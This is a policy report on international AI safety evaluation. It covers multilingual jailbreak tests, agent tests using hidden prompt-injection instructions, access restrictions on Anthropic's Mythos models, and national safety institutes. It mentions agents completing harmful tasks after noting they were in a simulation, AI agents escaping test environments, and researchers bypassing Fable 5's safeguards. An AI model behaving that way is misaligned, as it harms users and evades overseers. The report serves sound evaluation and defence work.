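Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America. Brazil, India and Indonesia were not members in July 2026, when UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) appeared, and Adan and colleagues still counted the same ten members in November. Although India had not joined the Network, the members planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which also records their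 agreement that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

Members help to write the Network's guidance on good practice and can join its tests. All the models named in its reports were already public, so membership has not visibly brought anyone earlier access. The Network had published three joint tests by October 2026. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. The model did substantially better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The pilot's report lists no African contributors, but Kenya took part in both later tests, which were larger.

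### The multilingual test

In the second joint test, finished in February 2025, the institutes checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes prompted two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

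The English set had 699 prompts on five kinds of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. In one prompt, a bank's chatbot is instructed to discuss only the logged-in customer's account, and the user tries to make it reveal another customer's balance. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, some by hand and some by machine with native speakers checking. Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages on its own testing platform, Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer). A third model and human annotators then judged each answer, and the human verdict counted when it differed from the model's.

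On average, the annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards in other languages lag slightly behind English, with every language within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. "Slightly" may understate the gap, because a fall in acceptable answers from 90% to 80% doubles the share of unacceptable ones.

The average also hides the results for jailbreaks, the category that matters most against a determined attacker. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest in every language, and especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Japan's institute ran its own tests and found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% for the other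 model. Overall, French scored only about one percentage point below English, but on jailbreaks both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French. Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the language in which its safeguards are weakest, so these gaps concern English-speaking countries too.

The models were not always safest in English. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points higher in its best other language than in English, and the other about 14 points higher.

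The Kiswahili results came from Kenya's annotators. The models sometimes answered in English or in a mixture of the two languages, repeated the question, or answered a different one. When asked what to do about a hacked online tax account, one model explained how to view the account's transactions. In more harmful answers, a model would warn that something was illegal and then give some of the steps, or promise not to reveal a secret word and then reveal it.

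The two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, much more than scores in most languages differed from those in English. A Kenyan ministry buying a chatbot would therefore do better to compare candidate models in Kiswahili than to worry about the language gap in general. The report does not show which model was which, so the ministry would have to run the comparison again.

Automated scoring was a partial success. The judging model disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The most common cause was that the model accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful content followed. Kiswahili was among the four languages below 5%, but its true disagreement rate may be higher because, as Japan's team notes, annotators could see the automated verdicts while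 making their own.

Vij and colleagues report that their results come from a single run in each language, apart from a few consistency checks, and that most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking. Translated prompts also kept their foreign settings. Canada's team found that some prompts about copyright no longer tested misuse under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's works had been out of copyright there since 2016. Both models date from 2024, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about the models on sale in late 2026. Each new model is still worth testing to see whether a jailbreak works better in Kiswahili than in English.

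### The test of AI agents

The third joint test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by Britain on cybersecurity. Singapore's strand used nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. It tested a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one on 156 tasks per language, with two other models as judges.

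Each agent had simulated tools, such as a mailbox or a payment function, and had to decide which to use. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless but included a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the hidden instruction and completed the task. The remaining requests were vague or risky. An agent might have to email a document to one of several people with the same name, and it passed if it asked which one or otherwise avoided the harm.

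The closed model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the open-weight model about 23%. These rates are far below those for chat answers, but they reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behavior. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work its tools on a vague one. Agents failed around 30% of the harmless tasks in English because they could not carry them out. A more capable agent would make fewer of these mistakes but might also complete more of the malicious tasks.

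The language gap was less clear than in the chat test. English came out slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but only because of the closed model. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages once they separated the results by model and type of risk. The test was probably too small to find one. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

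With *p* = 0.46 and *n* = 156, this gives 0.078, or almost eight percentage points in either direction. Each model was also run only once in each language, and translating the tools' code introduced faults. In some cases the agent still carried out the harmful task after writing that it was in a simulation.

Kenya did more in this test than in the previous one. Its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. It also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, annotated the results and helped to analyse the cybersecurity records. The new tasks made up only about 6% of the total, but the rest came from existing collections written with other countries in mind. In one of those tasks, the agent has to invent a person and apply for an American social security number, which has little relevance to a bank in Nairobi.

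The automated judges did badly. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of risk. When the judges disagreed with the annotators, they were usually too lenient. In one task, they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. A government that tested agents in Hindi with automated scoring alone could therefore conclude that they were safer than they are. Human annotators cost more, but India and Kenya have many people who speak these languages.

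### Who designs a test and who runs it

Kenya wrote tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues' framework, built around this difference, separates *design authority*, the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, control of the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on. Some evaluators with design authority set the rules, including what counts as harm. Others, like Kenya with its ten tasks, only supply tasks and translations under someone else's rules.

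Combining the two kinds of authority gives four arrangements.

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls at least part of the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator controls the design** | Dependent innovation, as in AfroBench, a benchmark of 64 African languages | Constrained independence, as at Sunbird AI in Uganda |
| **Others control all or part of the design** | Extractive collaboration, as with Kenya in the agent test | Execution without design, as with the EU AI Office in the agent test |

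Adan and colleagues then rated how independent the evaluators were, defining independence as the ability to choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and carry on afterwards, all without anyone else's approval. They applied the framework to twelve African projects dating from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers coded each project separately before agreeing on a result.

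Four of the twelve projects were extractive collaborations, including Kenya's part in both joint tests. In another, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who designed and ran the whole analysis. The analysis needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of hardware does not explain why the hospitals took no part in it.

Five projects were cases of dependent innovation. In one, the African research community Masakhane designed Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The remaining three had constrained independence, and two of those reached the highest rating without spending much money. Sunbird AI used a foundation grant to study speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, which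 took about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. A group of South African universities labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages with the help of volunteers, university computers and some paid cloud services.

The second dataset covers three joint tests and has 29 records, one for each institute that took part in each test. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Among the other members, Australia ran models in two tests, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office in one each. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs.

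### Whether access without control reproduces dependence

Adan and colleagues conclude that access without control can reproduce dependence. In their view, an evaluator that supplies tasks and translations for years may be no closer to running its own evaluation. Kenya is their main example. Its role grew from annotation to writing tasks between the second test and the third, but there is no record that it ran a model or gained the right to repeat either test. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but public records don't show any dedicated computing power.

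Canada makes the Kenyan case harder to interpret. It is a rich country with its own model builders, but like Kenya it translated, annotated and analysed, with no documented model run. Adan and colleagues take this as evidence that the way joint tests divide the work matters more than national income. It could equally mean that some institutes prefer to contribute what they do best. Singapore already had a working platform, and it would have been wasteful for ten institutes to each build one. As the paper acknowledges, the published records cannot show whether Kenya or Canada asked to run models and were refused, or never asked.

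The records are also incomplete. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records have no documented role. Reports tend to describe the leaders' work most fully, so they might not mention that another institute ran a few models.

A deeper problem is that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly built into the definitions. Adan and colleagues admit that they count being able to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They argue that the cases are still informative because design authority alone never raised independence above "partial". But their coding rules define "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, so a project with design authority and borrowed infrastructure could hardly have received any other rating.

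The two highly rated projects are also poor examples of how to test a frontier system. Sunbird AI evaluated speech models that it had trained itself, and the South African group adapted existing language models. Neither needed a foreign company's permission to query a closed model or remove its safeguards. A government that wanted to test the next Claude or GPT model as independently as Sunbird AI tested its own models would need an agreement with the developer, which none of the twelve projects had.

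Automated scoring gives the argument only limited support. In the agent test, the scoring was least reliable for Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu, the languages of countries with little or no control over it. But in the multilingual test, the automated judge did worst in Japanese, even though Japan co-led that part of the exercise and ran models itself, and Kiswahili was among the languages with the least disagreement. How much good training data a language has, and the extent to which annotators could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, may matter as much as who was in charge.

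The warning about dependence is reasonable, but the evidence for it is modest. The joint tests show a division of labour, which amounts to dependence only if Kenya could not do the work without the others. Kenya could repeat much of the multilingual test today, because the models were open-weight and the prompts and scoring tools are publicly available on Singapore's platform. It would need computing time and a few engineers, but nobody's permission. Testing a closed model before release or without its safeguards requires the developer's consent, however much local capacity Kenya has. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand, which would help most where the model is closed.

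Brazil, India and Indonesia could use the same public prompts without joining the Network. Neither of the two larger joint tests covered Portuguese or Indonesian, so Brazil and Indonesia would have to translate the prompts first. India could start sooner because Telugu prompts are already available and it has a public pool of chips to run the models on.

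## When another government controls access to the model

Governments that asked for Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model in 2026 mostly wanted to use it to find vulnerabilities in their own payment systems and power grids before attackers did. Their access depended on Anthropic and, increasingly, on US officials.

### Access for defence and access for evaluation

Defensive access lets a government's engineers use a model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. To do this, they need the source code for those systems and enough people to make the repairs. Evaluative access lets a government's testers judge how dangerous the model is, for instance by measuring how often it can break into a simulated network. They need permission to ask the model for harmful things, ideally with its safeguards off.

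A state can have access to a model for fixing its software without having access for testing the model's risks, or vice versa. Since 21 August 2026, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run its Claude Mythos 5 model over their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot prompt the model, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A bank could repair its payment software this way and still learn almost nothing about how Mythos 5 would help a criminal. In Britain, UK AISI helped test the safeguards of a sister model, Claude Fable 5, before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That work produced evidence about the safeguards but did not fix flaws in British systems such as hospital servers.

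Governments can use another country's evaluations of a model more easily than its defensive work. If a British team finds that a model can take over a corporate network, that finding also applies in Indonesia. But an American bank that scans its own code learns nothing about the code behind an Indian tax portal. According to UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears*, several governments and institutions asked Anthropic for either direct access or a detailed briefing on what the model had found. A briefing could give governments much of what they need to evaluate the model, but it would do little to help them defend their own systems.

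### April to early June: a short guest list

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. By the company's account, the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on. The flaw had gone undetected for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

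Anthropic shared the model for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The programme began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that others spent two months lobbying the company for a place. European banks held talks for weeks, until the US government stepped in. Payment Expert (2026) attributes the intervention to fears that the capabilities could reach the wrong hands or spread too widely overseas. The US government was therefore already influencing foreign access in May, before it had issued any formal order.

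On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries including India, to use its Mythos model. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that fewer than ten Indian organisations, public and private, received access. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations disclosed which ones they were. The Indian IT ministry and Nasscom, the software industry's association, had held meetings to seek access in the preceding weeks.

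It is unclear how much these organisations could do with the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) required each newcomer to pass security checks before getting access, and the US government intervened again only ten days later.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

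On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

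The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

The order did not cover Mythos Preview, but it affected who could use it. Cisco and Dragos, two of the early users, kept their access, while some invited organisations could no longer get in. Outlook Business, relaying a Bloomberg report, names the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among those turned away. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union negotiated for weeks and lost its access within days of getting an offer. An Indian organisation may have kept its access, as Cisco did, if it had finished its security checks by 12 June, or been turned away like ENISA if it had not, but no public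 account confirms which happened.

### Who regained access, and when

The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The State of AI, citing Reuters for the number, reports that the partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, whose foreign staff could also use the model. All the partners were American, Chatham House notes. The Indian government therefore had no access to Mythos 5, even though an Indian engineer at one of these companies could use it.

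On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Accounts differ on who regained access to Mythos 5. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that both models returned to users worldwide on 1 July, and a one-line update from Anthropic that day also describes access to both as restored. Anthropic's full post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is more specific and more credible. It says that Mythos 5 had been restored to a set of US organisations, and that Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including those abroad. Ordinary users had never had access to Mythos 5, so it could not have been restored to them.

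| Group | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| General public, all countries | 1 July | Never offered |
| More than 100 US organisations | 1 July | Cleared on 26 June |
| Glasswing partners outside the US | 1 July | Still waiting on 30 June; no documented date of return |
| Customers on the Enterprise plan | 1 July | Scan results and patches only, from 21 August |
| CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency | 1 July | Access to a Mythos model reported on 3 November, version not stated |

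Foreign partners therefore still depended on the US government after the legal restriction ended. In August, Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing with the US government. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into a larger vetting programme for security professionals, which has three levels of access.

### India's response

India began preparing well before it had access. CERT-In, the government agency that responds to cyberattacks on Indian networks, issued a high-severity advisory on 26 April, less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The agency warned that frontier models could find flaws, write exploits and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). In a 38-page blueprint published on 25 May, CERT-In (2026) recommends constant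 monitoring, fast repair and tight limits on what each user account can do, none of which requires access to Mythos.

The June order pushed the Indian government towards building AI infrastructure under domestic control, to soften the effect of any future restriction. Newspapers were reporting the plans within three days. According to an Economic Times report that Kumar recounts in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The government also wanted more data centres inside India.

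Domestic data centres alone would not have preserved access to American models in June. The Commerce Department's letter lifting the controls, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". A control that broad can apply to an American model even when it runs in a data centre in Mumbai. Domestic chips are a better safeguard when they run open-weight models, which an Indian agency can keep using whatever the US government decides, although it would have to accept a weaker model, at least for some months.

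India was still negotiating on 3 July, when S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said it was talking to American officials about joining Glasswing so that it could test its critical systems against Anthropic's models. A month earlier, however, Asia Insurance Post's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) had reported that government agencies were already among the Indian participants. Those agencies may not have included CERT-In, or the June order may have stopped them before they could start. On 13 July Krishnan still described American export restrictions as a hurdle, although the Commerce Department had lifted the ones on Mythos 5 two weeks earlier.

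Before the talks finished, CERT-In set up a test environment, which officials called a "war room", where staff used other AI models to look for and fix flaws in software. Krishnan described this as a dry run for Mythos.

IANS has published two versions of Krishnan's estimate of how well the substitutes worked. According to *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), existing models could carry out 60 to 70% of the testing exercise. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that the substitutes had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. These claims are different, because an agency could complete two-thirds of its planned tests with a model that misses all of the hardest flaws. Neither report explains how the figure was measured.

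A single percentage can also mislead when some tasks require a minimum level of skill. In the July tests, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far through a simulated network attack as the best American models, but it failed on all the Chrome flaws. CERT-In's substitutes were probably useful for finding common mistakes in ordinary code, but the estimate gives little idea of how many serious flaws they missed.

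On 3 November, sources at India's IT ministry said that CERT-In, the country's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos. They promised a slow process because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The caution is reasonable, because a government that gives a foreign company's model the code of its payment network shows outsiders where the network might be weak.

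CERT-In's access seems to be mainly for defence, although the agency plans to study the model's capabilities and risks before using it more widely. Anthropic has not published the terms, so it is unclear whether CERT-In is allowed to test the model with fewer safeguards, publish its findings or see the next version before release. Without those rights, the agency could repair a good deal of Indian software but would still depend on British and American testers to learn how dangerous the next model is.

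### Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya

Neither Brazil nor Indonesia has a documented request for Mythos or documented access to it. None of the reports on the June expansion mentions Kenya. The Financial Times's list of countries in the expansion, reproduced in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, includes India but not Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya.

A country's absence from that list is weak evidence that it was excluded. The list names 14 countries besides the United States, while Anthropic spoke of more than 15, so at least one is missing. Anthropic also did not name the governments that had asked for access or briefings, and a Brazilian or Indonesian ministry could have asked privately.

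Four days after the April announcement, *Soberania Cognitiva* (Coutinho, 2026), an article on a Brazilian defence site, treated the restriction as a problem of national sovereignty. Coutinho objects that Brazil gives up billions of reais in tax so that foreign companies can use Brazilian land and electricity to build AI capacity for other nations. This suggests that a government that grants tax breaks for data centres could ask for defensive access in return.

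Glasswing's selection criteria also favoured large countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. India's and Brazil's national payment systems could meet that standard. A system that serves only Kenyans could not, because Kenya has fewer than 60 million people.

### Whether scarcity protects the countries left out

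The case for restriction is that a tool for breaking into software is more dangerous to a country that repairs its systems slowly. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals could have used it to attack a Kenyan hospital within days, and the hospital might have needed months to respond. A restricted release gives defenders time, and it also helps countries without access. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and repairing them protects servers in Nairobi as much as those in New York.

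Opponents of restriction argue that it divides countries into those that can repair their systems early and those that cannot. Apple and Cisco will not scan the code of an Indonesian customs system. Repairs made elsewhere can even increase the danger for organisations that are slow to update, because attackers can work backwards from a published fix, as researchers did with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Chatham House also objects that shutting foreign safety institutes out of evaluation weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a common crisis.

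The events of 2026 support the first argument for April. Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws in the roughly five months before the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the first comparable open-weight model. That was less time than Anthropic had hoped for. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai had one in less than four. Anthropic describes checking, disclosing and patching the flaws as the bottleneck, so some known flaws stayed open for part of those five months.

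CERT-In got no head start, since news of its access came about seven weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. If the agency has one of the newer Mythos versions, it may still be ahead of most attackers, but it missed the period Glasswing was designed for. The few Indian organisations admitted in June did better, provided they could use the model.

The June order is harder to defend as protection for anyone. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so its tests deserve some suspicion, and the government's letter gave too little detail about its concern to allow a comparison. But if the tests are right, the order kept a defensive tool from foreign banks for 18 days while attackers could get the same capability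 elsewhere.

Some evidence also suggests that early access matters less than either argument assumes. On 15 October CERT-In warned of attacks by AI agents, some run by criminals and others that had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests. Both kinds exploited old, well-known flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). A government does not need Mythos to fix a flaw that has been public for years. But the attacks CERT-In has seen are a poor guide to the rest, and Mythos is most valuable for flaws that nobody knows about.

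A developer can keep a model from criminals without keeping it from foreign defenders, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could give access to one vetted agency per country, as it eventually did with CERT-In, and the number of people with direct access would grow only slightly. The scanning service it opened in August limits access further, because its users never control the model. Indonesia or Kenya could use such a service to check a national payment system if the system's operator were willing to show its code to an American company. Both routes still depend on Anthropic's consent, and an order from the US government could close them as abruptly as the one on 12 June.

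## National, shared and foreign safety institutes

A government that cannot test a model before its release has to learn about it from institutes that can, most of which are British or American. Setting up its own institute would cost money and take scarce staff, so the case for doing so depends partly on what the government now gets from foreign institutes and how much harm losing it would do.

### What governments borrow from foreign institutes

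A government depends on a foreign institute when it relies on something the institute supplies and could not replace it in time if the supply stopped. The most visible things institutes supply are findings, such as CAISI and UK AISI's measurement of how far Kimi K3 got through a simulated attack, which every other government could use for free. Institutes also supply methods, such as Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI gives away. They also choose what to test, and a government that runs no tests of its own in effect accepts that choice, because it hears only about the risks the institute looked for.

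Medicines regulators have relied on one another for decades. A regulator in a small country often approves a drug largely on the basis of the American or European assessment. The World Health Organization encourages this, provided the regulator remains responsible for its own decision. Repeating a trial on thousands of patients in every country would waste money and delay treatment, and a drug works in much the same way in most people. Findings about what a model can do apply just as well in other countries, because a model that can break into a bank's servers in Ohio can also break into identical servers in Surabaya.

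Test results from one country are less useful in another when local conditions affect them. Tablets that keep for years in a Belgian pharmacy may spoil in the heat and humidity of Jakarta, so regulators in hot countries ask for separate storage tests. Language has a similar effect on AI models. The Network's joint test found that their safeguards were weak in Kiswahili.

Adopting a foreign safety institute's priorities can do a government more harm than adopting its findings. In 1999 the maker of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield withdrew it in the United States because it occasionally caused a dangerous bowel obstruction. Few American children died of rotavirus, so the decision made sense there. In poorer countries the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine might well have prevented many more deaths than it caused. The finding about the side effect was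 correct everywhere, but whether it justified withdrawing the vaccine depended on how many children rotavirus was killing in each country.

The same ranking probably holds for AI. Relying on foreign findings does little harm as long as somebody can check them. Sharing methods is mostly an advantage because it makes results comparable, although a government that adopts an automated judge also adopts its flaws, such as grading Hindi answers too leniently. Relying on another country's choice of tests is the most harmful, partly because nobody notices when a test is missing.

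The comparison with medicines makes AI oversight look stronger than it is, because no AI developer needs approval from a Kenyan or Indonesian institute before releasing a model. A drug company has to apply to each country's regulator and hand over its data, so even a regulator that relies heavily on other regulators can ask questions and refuse approval.

### The case for a national institute

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that an Indian safety institute would provide expertise, help products meet the standards of several markets and strengthen India's position in international talks. The argument has become more urgent since then, but its premises do not all support the same kind of institute.

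One premise is that foreign tests miss local languages and systems. This is true for Brazil and Indonesia, whose languages appeared in neither of the Network's larger joint tests. Translating the tests would not be enough. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured wants tests for India to cover regional accents, caste, religion and income as well as language. He works in AI testing and would gain from more of it, but his concern is reasonable, because a British institute is unlikely to find out whether an AI hiring assistant marks down applicants whose surnames are associated with a lower caste.

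The usual objection is cost. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute £100 million in 2023, which is roughly a tenth of what Kenya's whole AI strategy calls for by 2030. But a language test is much cheaper than a British-style laboratory. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of English prompts, and testers want to know whether it does worse in Kiswahili. The number of prompts they need in each language is about

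n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates of acceptable answers. The 1.96 sets the usual 95% standard of evidence, and the 0.84 gives the testers an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.75, n is about 250. At two minutes an answer, people could judge both sets in about 17 hours. A gap of five points would take about 900 prompts per language, which is still a few weeks' work for one person. A university department could do this, so the premise supports local testing more than it supports a national institute.

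Another premise is that foreign priorities may change, as they did in 2026, when the American institute got a new name and closer ties to the White House. The Network had already dropped "Safety" from its name and now describes its work as the science of measurement. If foreign institutes stopped publishing their findings on cyberattacks, a country without testers would have no findings of its own to use instead.

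A Brazilian institute would help less than this suggests, because it would have no special right of access to unreleased models. Even Britain's institute lost early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 at Washington's request. A Brazilian institute could still test open-weight models and those on sale, but much of this would duplicate existing work. By December 2025, UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference. Some duplication is useful because British results are a check on American ones, but a tenth institute running the same English-language cyber tests would add very little.

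The strongest premise is that a state needs its own staff to interpret other people's evidence. When DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how far V4 Pro trailed American models, officials had to understand why the choice of benchmarks mattered before they could decide which to believe. Kenya's medicines regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, employs pharmacists who can interpret foreign drug trials rather than repeating the trials itself. A ministry that cannot interpret an evaluation has to trust a summary, often from the company selling the model.

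Finding staff is difficult because people who can evaluate a frontier model can earn far more at a developer, and an institute of six would struggle to do its work if two of them left. A government could instead place a few such people in its central bank and its cyber agency, where they would work close to the systems at risk. But they would have nobody to check their judgement, and each agency would tend to read only about its own risk. A small team that serves every ministry seems better, and it could start without large computers.

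Some advocates of safety institutes care more about influence than about testing. In late September 2026, the leaders of the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. In October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, objected to the two countries settling safety rules between themselves. An institute gives a country something to contribute to such talks, but probably won't get it invited. India was left out despite being one of the largest markets for AI products.

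### India's institute

People in India were discussing an AI safety institute well before the government announced one. After talking with people in industry, government and civil society, Chaudhuri (2024) sketched what it might look like in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*. That year, Tech Policy Press published an article arguing that India could run the first such institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between rich and poor countries.

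India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. The institute is to support Indian research, use Indian datasets and reflect the country's social and linguistic diversity. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which also funds Indian models. The announcement included no budget or staff numbers.

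By then the Mission had chosen eight projects and invited bids for more on five themes: watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. Risk assessment and stress-testing come closest to what UK AISI does. The other themes are worthwhile, but a deepfake detector, for example, can't warn a government that a new model is able to break into a payment network.

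By October 2026 the number of projects had grown to 13. Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, reports that Shrivastava expected more to follow "the formal constitution of the AI Safety Institute", which suggests that the institute had still not been formally constituted 20 months after the announcement. Two weeks earlier, however, Business Standard had described it as established. On 1 October, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that without one, others would define AI safety for the developing world and India would "inherit their answers".

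These accounts can all be right if India has a set of funded projects under the institute's name but not yet an organisation with its own testers. A hub-and-spoke institute can formally exist as soon as the ministry lists the spokes, but officials would still have no testing team to ask whether a newly released model is safe to connect to a tax portal.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event as Shrivastava that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". Indian researchers have published tests of social bias, so his claim is too sweeping if those count as safety benchmarks. It is fairer as a claim about tests for dangerous capabilities. If foreign developers ran an Indian benchmark in Hindi or Telugu before each release, India would have some say over what they test, even if its government could not examine the models beforehand.

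The institute's place inside the IndiaAI Mission also creates a conflict of interest. Shrivastava described innovation as one of the Mission's main aims, and the Mission may not welcome a report that an Indian model it pays for is unsafe. The conflict is milder for foreign models, although the government also wants foreign companies to build data centres in India. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), B. Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, and Jayat Joshi call for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access. They were writing after a summer in which AI agents escaped from their test environments.

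India's most useful access to a frontier model so far went to CERT-In, not the safety institute. CERT-In obtained Mythos in November, and it already had engineers and a duty to act on what they found. The institute might achieve more by lending CERT-In evaluation specialists than by competing with it for staff.

### Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia

Kenya became a founding member of the Network in November 2024, before India had a safety institute, so India's was not the first in the Global South. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team but no documented computing power, and its known work is on the joint tests.

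Kenya's experience suggests that a government can start with human annotators and add automated testing later. In the joint tests, Kenyan annotators described failures that no one could have understood from automated scores. Automated testing need not be expensive. UK AISI paid $46 for each full attempt at its simulated network attack with GLM-5.2, so a hundred attempts would cost $4,600 at that rate. Kenya would still need engineers who could set up the network, and finding them would be harder than finding the money.

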